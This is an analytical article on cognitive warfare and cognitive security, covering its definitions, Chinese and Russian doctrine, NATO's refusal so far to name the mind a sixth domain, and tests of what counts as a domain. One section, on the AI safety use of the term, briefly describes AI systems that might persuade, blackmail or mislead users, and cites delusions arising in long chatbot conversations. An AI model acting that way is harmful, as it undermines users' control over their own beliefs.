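# Cognitive security and the claim that the mind is a sixth domain of war

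## What cognitive warfare and cognitive security mean

Cognitive warfare is organised hostile action that aims to change how people perceive, reason and decide. Cognitive security is the protection of those faculties from outside manipulation. Both terms are recent, and their users disagree about how much they cover. Some military thinkers want the mind to count as a sixth domain of operations, alongside the five that NATO recognises: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

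The Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger is a typical example of cognitive warfare. From 2022, a Moscow contractor, the Social Design Agency, put up copies of European news and government websites at addresses similar to the real ones. The fake pages carried articles opposing both sanctions on Russia and support for Ukraine, and social media posts directed readers to them. *Smoke and Mirrors*, a brief for the European Union's security studies institute (Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková, 2025), argues that both the campaign and the wide press coverage of its exposure made it harder for people online to tell fiction from reality.

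Doppelgänger was an influence operation: a coordinated effort to shift the beliefs or behaviour of an audience, usually with its source or intent hidden. When a foreign power is behind such an effort, the European Union speaks of foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. Military vocabulary is narrower. A 2025 report by the alliance's chief scientist, NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, defines psychological operations as planned communication to approved audiences, with the purpose of influencing their perceptions, attitudes and behaviour. Information operations, in the same scheme, are a staff function. Officers advise on and coordinate all the military's information activities so that they act on an adversary's will, understanding and capability. Strategic communication is the outer box that holds both of these together with public affairs. (American doctrine long drew the boxes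 differently and put psychological operations inside information operations, next to electronic warfare and military deception.)

The chief scientist's report defines cognitive warfare broadly enough to include all of these. Those who wage it need not pick a specific audience or know how behaviour will change. They need not be soldiers, and they often want to cause chaos without crossing the threshold of armed conflict. By that standard, Doppelgänger fits cognitive warfare better than a psychological operation, because a contractor aimed it at whole publics.

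*Definitional ambiguity in cognitive warfare* (Nilsson, Haga and Hellström, 2026) reviews 52 publications that centre on the term and traces its first use to a 1996 thesis at the United States Air University, in which Arden Dahl used it for stress and deception directed at an enemy's commanders. Few people used the term until the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency revived it in a 2017 speech. In 2020, NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which plans the alliance's future forces, began work on a concept of cognitive warfare. The practice is far older than the term, and Marsili's *Cognitive Warfare in Historical Perspective* follows it from Cold War psychological operations to AI-driven campaigns. In Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test* (2026), Matt Armstrong complains that the new name makes the practice seem new when it is not.

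### What people think and how they think

The case that cognitive warfare is new rests largely on a distinction François du Cluzel (2021) drew in a study that Allied Command Transformation sponsored but did not endorse. In his account, information warfare tries to control the flow of information, while cognitive warfare attacks trust and the capacity to know. Its goal is "not to attack what individuals think but rather the way they think". Du Cluzel's example is the COVID-19 pandemic. People published so much about the disease, some of it deliberately slanted, that readers could no longer weigh it. Sources lost credibility, and readers who wanted an end to the uncertainty fell back on their biases, which could happen without their believing any particular falsehood.

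Yin and Heng's *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI* uses a shared document to explain the same idea. The final draft is like a cognitive state, or what someone believes at a given moment, and the version history is like the cognitive process that led to it. Leaflets and broadcasts change what people see and hear, while a cognitive operation, in Yin and Heng's sense, interferes with how they reason about it. A workshop report from Innovation Hub (2023), the NATO-linked forum that also published du Cluzel, makes a similar distinction: information warfare tries to control what a population sees, psychological warfare what it feels, and cognitive warfare how it thinks and reacts.

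Critics doubt that the older fields were ever limited to content. Nilsson and colleagues point to Paul Linebarger, who in the 1940s described psychological warfare as the application of psychology to the conduct of war, and to the French theorist Jacques Ellul, who saw propaganda as a way to incite action. (Du Cluzel also quotes Ellul.) In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?*, US Army officer Cole Livieratos argues from practice that psychological operations have always targeted an adversary's decisions, and that in a conventional war they look almost exactly like what people now call cognitive warfare.

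The idea of changing "how" people think is also ambiguous. Nilsson and colleagues observe that the literature shifts between two claims, that an attacker alters someone's cognitive functions and that an attacker uses psychology to exploit existing biases. For example, a drug that impaired memory would change the way a person thinks, whereas a forged newspaper page exploits the reader's habit of trusting a familiar layout and may leave that habit unchanged. "Neuroweapons" fall under the first claim, but discussion of them in the publications under review was mostly theoretical, with few examples and often no definition.

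One defender, James Giordano, who worked on NATO's early studies, insists in *Cognitive Warfare 2026* (2026) that the subject is more than "PSYOPS with better tools". Alessia Dorigoni's *Beyond Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) probably makes the better argument, though she dislikes the warfare label. It argues that many operations are meant to make people hesitate. Officials who cannot tell which reports are genuine spend longer on checks, wait for colleagues to agree and act late, even though none of them has changed an opinion. This outcome is different from persuasion, and a count of changed opinions would miss it. But one forged article can persuade some readers and merely confuse others, so du Cluzel's distinction works better for classifying aims and effects than for classifying operations.

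### Broad and narrow definitions

In *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, Dick divides writers into minimalists and maximalists according to how much they include in the term. Minimalists treat cognitive warfare as a branch of information warfare or psychological operations. In their view, states wage it intentionally, mainly through disinformation and mainly online. Maximalists also include insurgents and terrorist groups as attackers, whole societies as targets, and physical force as a method if it is meant to affect minds. Dick sides with the maximalists because a definition that isn't tied to particular methods will still apply as technology changes. The proposed definition covers state and non-state actors who influence or interrupt the cognition of civilians and soldiers, by kinetic or non-kinetic means, "to achieve a strategic advantage". That last phrase suggests a purpose, which fits poorly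 with Dick's view that cognitive warfare can occur without explicit intent.

Frank Hoffman, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"*, restricts the term to targeted messages and nonviolent methods, which would exclude the maximalists' physical attacks. Deppe and Schaal (2024) propose more testable criteria in *Cognitive warfare*. An attack counts if it seeks to alter the targets' cognition, is part of a hostile contest between powers (above or below the threshold of war), and is enabled or amplified by technology. Doppelgänger meets all three criteria, but a Roman general who spreads rumours before a battle does not meet the technology criterion. A later article in Small Wars Journal uses the example of such a general to show why a definition without limits is of little use to a modern military.

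Nilsson and colleagues used a language model to help group the definitions in the 52 publications they studied, so the shares are rough. About 85% fitted the loosest definition, in which cognitive warfare targets human cognition to shape behaviour and gain an advantage. Only about 25% fitted the tightest, a covert form of conflict that attacks knowledge, trust and social cohesion. Nineteen of the 52 did not distinguish cognitive warfare from related concepts. Nilsson and colleagues worry that if every form of influence is war, the word loses its analytical and legal meaning, though they grant that a vague term can still help an institution raise awareness and secure funding. Funding is a current issue in the United States, where Livieratos notes that Congress has ordered the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare and explain how it relates to psychological operations and information warfare.

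### Three uses of cognitive security

For governments, "cognitive security" is the defensive side of cognitive warfare. Catena and colleagues define it as the protection of perception and decision-making from external manipulation, and they want the European Union to write it into defence planning. They focus more on the weaknesses that make manipulation possible, such as biases and emotional contagion, than on the enemy's messages. Dorigoni prefers the term to "cognitive warfare" on the related grounds that talk of war encourages governments to react to campaigns already under way.

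A second group of writers focuses on the individual. Yin and Heng describe cognitive security as sovereignty over one's own inner mental landscape, and their concerns include companion chatbots and classroom habits. In this sense, a company that designs a chatbot to keep lonely users talking could threaten cognitive security, and so could a person's own government, even with no foreign power involved.

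The third use comes from AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm. Jacob Steinhardt's LessWrong post *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (jsteinhardt, 2026) defines cognitive security as "the ability of humans to maintain control over their beliefs and actions". The post anticipates AI systems that can persuade people of any position, draw users away from reality, blackmail them or produce very convincing falsehoods. Its present-day cases include delusions that developed during long chatbot conversations, and a video call on which deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues led an employee of the engineering firm Arup to wire $25.6 million to fraudsters. In this use of the term, the danger can come from the AI system itself, without a hostile operator. One reader objected under the post that people don't control their beliefs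 but only have some influence over them, which they share with mentors, friends and advertisers. That seems right, and the question then becomes which outside influences are acceptable.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in a 2020 report for the Alan Turing Institute, used the related but distinct term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, distributes and assesses reliable information. Courts, laboratories, newspapers and statistical offices do much of that work. A country can have cognitive security without epistemic security, or the reverse. If a government closes its statistical office, even careful readers will lack reliable figures to assess. A voice clone may still fool people in a country with excellent newspapers.

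### Persuasion, manipulation and three regularities

Researchers use "persuasion" broadly to mean any influence, fair or unfair, aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the target's ability to reason. A leaflet that sets out the costs of a treaty is persuasion, but printing it under a forged newspaper masthead makes it manipulation as well, even if every figure in it is correct. For doubtful cases, Catena and colleagues recommend a four-part test from Swedish research. The criteria are whether the source or purpose is hidden, whether there is intent to harm, whether the disruption is out of proportion to any benefit, and whether the activity amounts to covert interference.

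Arguments about how well these methods work often cite a few findings from psychology. One is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more if you have encountered it before. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino showed it in 1977 by asking students to rate the truth of plausible statements on a seven-point scale in three sessions, two weeks apart. Average ratings of repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings of new ones did not rise. The gain was modest, but repeating a claim takes little effort, which is the argument for flooding an audience with it.

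Motivated reasoning is the habit of judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed a table of invented figures on handgun bans and crime to about 1,100 Americans. Participants who were good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. People who fear influence operations conclude that an audience will accept a flattering message without checking it, while sceptics conclude that an audience will reject a message that offends it.

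People also conform to what they take to be the majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students compared the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students followed the group in about 37% of those trials, while students working alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. People who run fake accounts try to create the appearance of such majorities. In a 2013 study, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on a small scale by adding single fake votes to comments on a news-sharing site. A fake "up" vote at the start raised a comment's final score by 25% on average, but other users soon cancelled out fake "down" votes.

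### How to measure a persuasive effect

A persuasive effect is the difference in attitude between people who received a message and a comparison group who did not. Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 adults to read an article against a trade treaty and another 1,000 to read about beekeeping. Afterwards, 46% of the treaty readers and 50% of the beekeeping readers support the treaty, so the measured effect is 4 percentage points. Because chance decided who read what, the researchers can attribute the gap to the article, within a margin of error. Here the margin is about 4.4 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 1.4 points.

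The choice of comparison matters as much as the calculation. If a language model wrote the article, and a human-written one would have brought support down to 47%, then the AI contributed one point beyond what a person could do. The effect may also shrink over time, from four points on the day to perhaps one point a month later. Reach matters too, because the researchers paid their participants to read the article. If only 2% of a country's voters saw it and it moved them by the full four points, national support would fall by 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 points.

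All of this measures what people think. To test du Cluzel's claim about how they think, researchers would need to measure other outcomes, such as how well people tell true headlines from false ones or how long officials take to decide. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they test their models for manipulation. Livieratos thinks it can't be solved in battle, where nobody can observe what an enemy commander would have decided otherwise.

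No single kind of evidence settles whether such operations work. Doctrine records what armed forces intend, and conceptual argument can expose a muddled category, but neither measures an effect. Experiments measure effects, but on people who have agreed to pay attention. Tests of AI models show what a model will do when asked. Investigators of real campaigns can often identify the operators and count their posts, but seldom learn whether anyone changed their mind. Field studies look for that change in whole populations, where other causes are hard to rule out, and simulations depend on their builders' assumptions. Trials of defences and the record of state programmes provide evidence about what protection achieves and what its drawbacks are. Little of the measurement comes from publications on cognitive warfare itself. Nilsson and colleagues classed 44 of the 52 they reviewed as primarily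 conceptual and three as primarily empirical.

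## What military doctrine says about the mind as a battleground

Doctrine is the set of principles an armed force issues to its officers so that they plan and fight in a common way. Officers build units, courses and budgets around it, so it shows how a force has organised itself as well as what it intends. But its writers seldom test the methods they recommend.

Much of what people quote as doctrine on cognitive warfare also has less authority than actual doctrine. Officers have to follow a manual, but a concept paper only proposes what a future manual might contain, and an article in a military journal represents only its author's views. Many of the Chinese texts that Western analysts quote are journal articles, while NATO's best-known texts on the subject are research reports and concept papers.

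### China's cognitive domain operations

Chinese officers were writing about a cognitive domain as early as 2002, and the volume of this writing rose steeply from 2014, according to Frank Hoffman's survey for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. The idea developed alongside an older and more official one, the "three warfares", which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) adopted in 2003 as part of its political work, the branch responsible for party loyalty, morale and propaganda. Public opinion warfare is meant to sway audiences at home and abroad, psychological warfare to demoralise enemy soldiers and civilians, and legal warfare to win support through domestic and international law. In a blockade of Taiwan, for example, Beijing might describe the operation as a customs inspection under Chinese law, show Taiwanese viewers footage of tankers turning back, and tell foreign audiences that the dispute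 is internal. Hoffman thinks only the legal part falls outside what most people mean by influence operations or cognitive warfare.

In 2017 the Chinese Major General He Fuchu forecast that operations would spread from the physical and information domains to a "domain of consciousness", and that "the human brain will become a new combat space". Victory would then require biological, cognitive and "intelligence" dominance. Another Chinese text lists the cognitive domain alongside land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, which would make it the seventh domain, not the sixth.

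The PLA's term is "cognitive domain operations". Hoffman quotes three Chinese military analysts who describe them as an attack on the enemy's will to fight, with the brain as the main combat space. The attacker looks for the enemy's fears, anxieties and suspicions and uses "soft-kill methods" to make them worse, until people mistrust one another and doubt their own decisions. This is close to the hesitation that Dorigoni considers the real aim of many operations.

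Other Chinese authors focus on battlefield commanders. Yang Cunshe writes about thickening the fog of war through interference, confusion and blocking, so that an opponent makes more mistakes. Another author accepts that an army must still destroy command hubs and early-warning systems, but wants those strikes to include cognitive attacks. For instance, if missiles knocked out two of a country's five radars, a few false tracks on the others might lead its officers to distrust all five. Two researchers expect "cognitive confrontation", a contest over which side understands the battle faster and better, to replace the struggle for control of land, air and sea. That forecast seems inconsistent with the number of warships and missiles the PLA keeps acquiring.

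More specific texts are better evidence of intent. Researchers from China's psychological warfare unit have called for faster work on tools to release propaganda on social platforms in real time, synthesise voices with deep learning, and track the mood of internet users. An article in the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal proposes "brain strengthening" for China's own troops through neurofeedback (training people with live readings of their brain activity) and electromagnetic stimulation. Partly because of such writing, Hoffman ends by widening his initial definition of cognitive warfare to cover efforts to improve decisions as well as degrade them, and to include violent methods.

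There is less evidence that cognitive warfare works. Taiwan's defence ministry says China wants to cause "mental disarray and confusion" and weaken the island's determination to defend itself. Yet Hoffman reports that research from a centre the Taiwanese government set up to counter Beijing's narratives found China not very effective, despite continued pressure, though such a centre has some reason to reassure the public. Hoffman also corrects Taiwanese scholars who place cognitive warfare inside a party strategy of "unrestricted warfare". That phrase comes from the title of a 1999 book by two PLA colonels, and its use here shows how easily a book by officers can be mistaken for state strategy.

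### Russia and reflexive control

Russian officers rarely write about "cognitive warfare". Their nearest equivalent is reflexive control, which the Soviet mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed in the 1960s. In the definition Hoffman quotes, one side passes its opponent "motives and grounds" that lead the opponent to make a decision that the first side wants and that harms the opponent.

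Suppose an attacker can cross a river at a northern or a southern site, and the defending commander has a single reserve brigade, which can stop a crossing at only one of them. The attacker first studies how the commander decides. Captured orders show that the commander sends the brigade to whichever site looks more likely, judging mainly by where bridging equipment appears. The attacker wants the brigade in the north, so they work out what the commander would have to believe to send it there.

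The defending commander puts the chance of a northern crossing at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. The attacker only needs to raise that above 50%, and puts up dummy pontoons near the northern site, where the defender's drones will find them. The commander thinks pontoons are 2.25 times as likely to appear there before a northern crossing as before a southern one, so the odds become 2.25 × 2/3 = 1.5, or 3 to 2, which is a 60% chance. Having reasoned correctly from evidence the enemy chose, the commander moves the brigade north, and the attack comes in the south.

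The same arithmetic shows how the method fails. A commander who thinks the enemy would put pontoons in the north whatever its plan learns nothing from them and stays at 40%. One who expects a bluff becomes more confident that the attack will come in the south. The attacker therefore has to work out how the commander sees the attacker, which is where the word "reflexive" comes from. It also has to know the commander well, because false information must fit its target, including, as Hoffman stresses, the target's emotions and culture. An attacker can learn these things much more easily about one headquarters than about a whole electorate.

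Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's concept of cognitive warfare, describes a possible real case in *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* (2025), without using the Russian term. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed civilians in Ghouta, near Damascus, a year after President Obama had called the use of such weapons a "red line". Russian broadcasters, diplomats and online proxies suggested that the attack was a false flag or that the footage was staged. They could draw on the mistrust left by false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. The United States hesitated, dropped its planned strikes and accepted a deal that Russia had brokered.

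Krewson treats this as one of the clearest examples of cognitive warfare against command and control. The sequence of events fits that reading but doesn't establish the cause. Britain's House of Commons had voted against taking part, Congress was reluctant, and the deal offered a way to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons without a war. Obama might have made the same choice if the Russian outlets had stayed silent. To attribute the decision to the campaign, a historian would need to show that the doubts it spread reached the decision-makers and influenced their choice.

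Hoffman finds that Russian writers have moved from reflexive control towards the broader idea of perception management. From 2010 two retired officers, Sergei Chekinov and Sergei Bogdanov, argued that Russia should answer the West's military superiority with asymmetric means. They wrote that the opening period of a war could decide it and would combine military operations with subversion, provocations and psychological attacks. Later they described a "new generation warfare" that uses information and psychological campaigns to gain superiority over the opponent. In 2013 the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, said that non-military means had in many cases become more effective than weapons. Western commentators treated the speech as a "Gerasimov doctrine". Mark Galeotti, who coined that phrase, apologised for it in Foreign Policy in 2018 and explained that no such doctrine existed.

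Russian boasts need similar care. One of President Putin's advisers declared that "Russia interferes in your brains" and that foreigners could do nothing about it. The remark shows that someone close to the Kremlin wanted a reputation for mind control, but it isn't evidence of success, and foreigners who repeat it as proof help to build that reputation. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, counts military exercises, sabotage and exaggerated reports of battlefield progress as part of Russian cognitive warfare, because all of them can erode an opponent's will to act. This is the institute's own label, which Moscow generally doesn't use.

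### NATO has not adopted a sixth domain

NATO does not recognise the mind as a sixth domain of operations, though it is often said to. The alliance's terminology database lists five domains. A 2025 report published by NATO's chief scientist, Steen Søndergaard, states that cognition is "not recognized as a separate domain" and treats it as a dimension that cuts across all five. The report's disclaimer says that it does not represent NATO's official position, so the database is the better authority on this point.

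NATO has not adopted a sixth domain, but someone who read several texts connected with the alliance could easily suppose that it had. In 2020 the Innovation Hub, working for Allied Command Transformation, suggested that NATO consider a sixth domain, which it called the "Human Domain". France hosted the first NATO scientific meeting on cognitive warfare in June 2021, and the published proceedings include a chapter by Hervé Le Guyader titled "Cognitive Domain: A Sixth Domain of Operations". That autumn Allied Command Transformation invited inventors to propose ways of protecting "the cognitive domain of NATO forces".

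In 2021 NATO adopted a long-term plan, the Warfighting Capstone Concept, with "cognitive superiority" among its five priorities. The plan uses the term to mean understanding the operating environment and potential adversaries better than those adversaries do, so that commanders can anticipate, decide and act sooner. Much of that depends on intelligence and good staff work. Allied Command Transformation has since defined cognitive warfare as the fight for cognitive superiority, through military and non-military activities that gain and protect an advantage. The term's meaning has thus shifted from knowing more than an opponent to contesting what both sides think.

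Søndergaard's report proposes three responses to cognitive attack: degrade adversaries' capabilities to influence behaviour, withstand attacks and recover from them (which the report calls resilience), and improve human and technological cognition above its present baseline. For example, if a forged video of a surrender order reached a brigade, a cyber unit could shut down the accounts spreading it (degrade). The staff could follow a rehearsed procedure for confirming orders and keep working in the meantime (withstand). Software that compared the video with known recordings might let them spot the forgery faster than they could unaided (improve).

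The report is less clear about whether NATO would carry out such attacks itself. It describes the studies behind it as purely defensive, but Søndergaard's foreword calls for investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare". The studies are also hard for outsiders to judge. By April 2025 NATO's science organisation had begun, planned or proposed 20 research activities on the subject, involving 26 allied and partner countries, but only six are open to the public. The published model sets out seven areas of knowledge that planners need, from neuroscience to adversaries' methods, and relates them to the "OODA loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that Western officers use to describe a commander's decisions. The model helps to organise research but does not estimate how often an attack on that cycle succeeds.

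Krewson's concept, which NATO's Military Committee commissioned, is the closest step to doctrine. In it, cognitive warfare can run through any domain and target machines as well as people. But Krewson reports that participants at a NATO communicators' conference in September 2025 wanted the alliance to treat it as "a contested domain in its own right", so the argument inside NATO continues. Some of Krewson's support for the concept is weak. Krewson writes that logic drives 2–15% of human thinking, while emotion, instinct and unconscious processes drive 85–90%. The ranges don't match (if 2% is logical, the rest is 98%), and it is hard to imagine an experiment that could count thoughts this way. A better observation comes from a 2023 simulation, in which most national representatives agreed that their country needed to address cognitive warfare, but very few felt personally vulnerable to it.

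In January 2026 Giordano urged NATO to turn its chief scientist's report into working capabilities. The recommendations included permanent teams to watch for signs of cognitive attack, training and protection for troops, doctrine for cognitive operations, and ethical and legal rules. They suggest that NATO had so far studied the subject more than it had acted on it.

### How other states divide up war

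National armed forces don't have to copy NATO's list of five domains. Two Swiss officers, Patrick Hofstetter and Flurin Jossen, compare several of these forces in *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain*, using sources up to 2023. They regard NATO's list as partly a political consensus, since every member had to agree to it.

| State or force | Divisions of war | Place of the mind |
|---|---|---|
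| NATO | Five domains | A dimension across all five |
| Spain | Six domains | A domain of its own |
| Switzerland | Seven domains, including information and the electromagnetic spectrum | No domain of its own; information is the nearest |
| France | Five domains and two "fields", information and electromagnetic | No field of its own; information is the nearest |
| Italy | Five domains, three dimensions and two environments | A cognitive dimension |
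| US Army | Five domains and three dimensions | A human dimension across all five |

France treats both its domains and its fields as places of confrontation, but only the domains have their own command structures. Calling the mind a domain may therefore mean promising a headquarters and a budget for it, whereas calling it a "dimension" means existing commanders should take it into account. Hofstetter and Jossen would leave cognitive effects to those commanders, though they accept that an information domain could take on some of the work if a country wants one for other reasons.

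Spain is the strongest case of a separate cognitive domain, although the official text Hofstetter and Jossen cite for it is a defence technology strategy, not an operational manual. They also list Poland, but their source is a 2018 journal article by Zbigniew Modrzejewski on Polish information operations, which is not enough to establish what Polish doctrine says. Japan's 2022 National Defense Strategy covers the cognitive side of conflict under information warfare. Taiwan's defence ministry describes cognitive warfare as a Chinese threat rooted in intelligence, psychological and public opinion warfare, but this does not establish how Taiwan divides its own operations.

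### Official warnings in 2026

By the end of 2026, heads of intelligence services were using this vocabulary too. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, chief of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum that the front line had moved closer to home, with drones, sabotage, assassination plots, and "cyber and cognitive warfare designed to divide us". In the official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, she adds that hostile acts below the threshold of war have "no doctrine or established norms". Governments find it hard to know when and how to respond, and the risk of miscalculation grows.

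The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that the MI6 chief expects more cognitive warfare as Russia "dramatically increases its misinformation budget" and AI allows personalised manipulation on a larger scale. Her example was a "completely fake" story that week about a call between the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and President Macron of France. Russia has repeatedly denied waging hybrid warfare. Burnham had said in September, when he announced a centre to counter Russian disinformation, that Moscow spends about £1.3 billion a year on information manipulation, according to Radio Svoboda's Ukrainian-language report *British Prime Minister Announces Creation of a Centre to Fight Russian Disinformation*.

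These statements deserve some weight because intelligence chiefs see evidence that the public does not, but that also makes them hard to check. Neither the amount spent nor the existence of a fake story shows how many people changed their minds. The claim about personalised manipulation is the most important if it is right. Reflexive control depends on close knowledge of the target, and AI that could supply that knowledge for millions of people would remove the main obstacle to using the technique on a whole population.

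American commanders worry more about trust in information. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu in August that his own staff had pranked him with deepfakes. He said that anyone outside the "inside crew" probably couldn't have told them from real recordings. Bradley argues in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* that doubt about what is true could weaken the country's ability to unite against an attack. A military counter-intelligence official told the same outlet that "AI has made deception scalable" and that every source of information would become more suspect.

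The same technology makes Bradley's forces faster. He credited close coordination of intelligence and cyber support with the April rescue of an F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines. An intelligence official described a picture for operators that combines dozens or even thousands of data sources and updates every 15 minutes. This gives an enemy a new target, because altering the data can mislead every unit that relies on it without deceiving any person directly. Bradley said he expects AI agents to attack the government's data and that the government is working to protect it. A former State Department official said foreign influence on the public has become harder to detect because federal monitoring offices have closed. Analysts elsewhere in government who notice a campaign are now less likely to report it, the official said, because the work is "not going to be a career-enhancing move".

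## Whether the mind is a sixth domain of war

NATO recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations at its Warsaw summit in 2016 and added space in 2019. Writers who want to add the mind use arguments similar to those made for cyberspace and space. They argue that hostile states have found a new place to attack, that nobody in the armed forces is in charge of it, and that recognition would make the armed forces put someone in charge.

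### The case for a sixth domain

The proposal reached NATO partly as fiction. In early 2020 Hervé Le Guyader, a French engineer, recommended the "human mind" as the next domain in an essay for Allied Command Transformation. The command asked for a sequel, which Le Guyader wrote with the American novelist August Cole. In the sequel, *Cognitive: A Sixth Domain of Operations* (2020), the fictional Professor Béthany explains the idea to General Weaver, a NATO commander who is also fictional. Du Cluzel then made the case in nonfiction, and *The Future of Cognitive Security as the new SIXTH Domain Battleground* (2026), by the philosopher and neuroscientist Nayef Al-Rodhan, updates it.

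The argument starts from the premise that armies take ground and navies sink ships to make somebody give in, so everything they do in the five recognised domains is ultimately meant to affect people. Du Cluzel argues that success in those five can win battles and campaigns, but "only the human domain can achieve the final and full victory". The study's example is Afghanistan, where Western forces missed their strategic goals and never properly understood the society they were fighting in.

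That was already true in Clausewitz's day, but the advocates think technology has made it easier to influence people outside one's own army. Commanders used to treat the human factor as more or less constant, because they could train their own soldiers but had few ways to influence anyone else. Now, according to Al-Rodhan, an attacker can use people's browsing habits, social media and biometric data to infer who is anxious or impulsive, and send them a suitable message at a moment of uncertainty. The method is cheap, deniable and needs no army, while defending against it is expensive. Du Cluzel points out that a state can wage cognitive warfare without any link to a military conflict, and that it may never end, since there is no peace treaty to conclude it.

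A fleet or an air force can't intercept a cognitive attack, which may pass through all five domains or none in particular. Armed forces build their capabilities domain by domain, so if NATO recognised a sixth, its planners would have to work through their standard checklist of doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership, personnel, facilities and interoperability. Member states that had ignored the threat would have to take part. Du Cluzel adds that recognition takes years, so a late start could leave the alliance preparing for an outdated kind of war.

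Of these steps, the one about technology gives the strongest support for a sixth domain. If attackers can directly reach a whole population's judgement, they can influence a government's decisions without going through its armed forces. The step about the purpose of war gives less support than it seems to, because if all military action aims at the enemy's will, then affecting that will could be the purpose of the existing domains. *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, from the newsletter 360isr, starts from the same premise and concludes that cognitive warfare is the shared purpose of every domain and should not be "bolted on" as another one.

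### A human domain or a cognitive one

Cole and Le Guyader want a "human" domain, despite the title of their essay. Béthany tells Weaver that a cognitive domain would make headlines but be "a half-baked decision", because thinking is only part of what makes people vulnerable. The professor lists more than twenty fields in which adversaries look for weak points, from demography and law to voting systems and religious studies. For example, an attacker who wanted to divide a country along religious lines would need to know its history and electoral map, and would get little help from brain science.

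In the NATO proceedings of 2022, Le Guyader gives two further reasons. The first is that biotechnology and nanotechnology may threaten people's bodies as well as their thinking, and a cognitive domain might not cover these technologies. The second is tactical. Le Guyader writes that "there can only be one sixth domain", and there are several candidates, including the electromagnetic spectrum. If a cognitive domain competed with a human domain, cognition would look like only part of the human one.

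A human domain this broad conflicts with one of the tests Le Guyader accepts, that no domain may be fully encompassed by another. Le Guyader writes that the social sciences and humanities, which are the basis of the human domain, encompass all five existing domains, and calls the human domain their "womb". If the human domain contains land, sea and air, those three fail the test. Du Cluzel also prefers the word "human", but the study's working definition effectively describes a much narrower cognitive domain, covering operations that target "the cognitive capacities of individuals and/or communities", mainly with digital tools.

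### Six criteria

Official definitions did little to settle this dispute. In 2019, *Defining the ‘Domain’ in Multi-Domain*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, found that the alliance had no doctrinal definition of a domain, and the paper had to borrow from outside writers. One of them, Peter Garretson, called a domain "a space in which forces can manoeuvre to create effects". NATO's 2022 definition, a specified sphere of capabilities and activities, is broad enough to cover almost anything NATO chose to specify.

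Both sides therefore turned to a checklist by two retired American officers, Allen and Gilbert, in *Qualifying the Information Sphere as a Domain*. They devised its six criteria, all of which a domain must meet, to support their case for an "information sphere" that includes cyberspace. Le Guyader states that the human domain "clearly" meets all six but discusses only the second. Hofstetter and Jossen apply all six to cognition in *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain*. The last column below follows their verdicts, with examples added. The entries for air and cyberspace are inferences from how forces operate there.

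| Criterion | Air | Cyberspace | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating there requires unique capabilities | Yes: aircraft, air defences | Yes: intrusion tools, network defence | Disputed: everyone thinks, and messages use existing channels |
| No other domain fully encompasses it | Yes | Yes among NATO's five; no if information is a domain | Yes among NATO's five; doubtful if information is a domain |
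| Both sides' capabilities can be present | Yes: rival aircraft share the sky | Yes: intruders and defenders share a network | Loosely: rival messages reach the same person |
| One side can exert control | Yes: air superiority | In part: a side can hold particular networks | Doubtful: nobody has defined control of opinion |
| It offers synergy with other domains | Yes: aircraft cover advancing troops | Yes: a hack blinds a radar before a raid | Yes: a feint draws reserves away |
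| It allows asymmetric action across domains | Yes: a drone destroys a tank | Yes: malware halts a port | Yes: a rumour empties a garrison |

Nobody disputes the last two rows. Deception and surprise have helped weaker forces since antiquity, and Hofstetter and Jossen concede both points at once.

Presence and control are harder to establish in the mind than in the air. When one air force gains superiority, its opponent finds out quickly because it loses aircraft. If a pensioner in Riga hears a Russian broadcast in the morning and a Latvian rebuttal in the evening, both sides have reached the same mind, but neither controls it, and the pensioner may dismiss them both. Hofstetter and Jossen note that states of mind belong to individuals, whereas military planners deal with whole theatres. Planners could consider collective states such as panic or public opinion, but then an information domain,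 where psychological operations already take place, seems the more useful category.

The second criterion depends on which other domains exist. If NATO adopted an information domain, it might absorb cognition, but it would also absorb cyberspace, which Allen and Gilbert put inside their information sphere. So the criterion can help choose between two candidate domains, but it doesn't show that either is a real division of war.

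### Unique capabilities and neurotechnology

Ordinary persuasion does not clearly meet the first criterion. Leaflets, broadcasts and fake accounts need skilled people, but psychological operations units have employed such people for decades without having a domain of their own. The advocates therefore rely on newer tools from nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which they call NBIC. Weapons that acted directly on the nervous system would certainly count as a unique capability.

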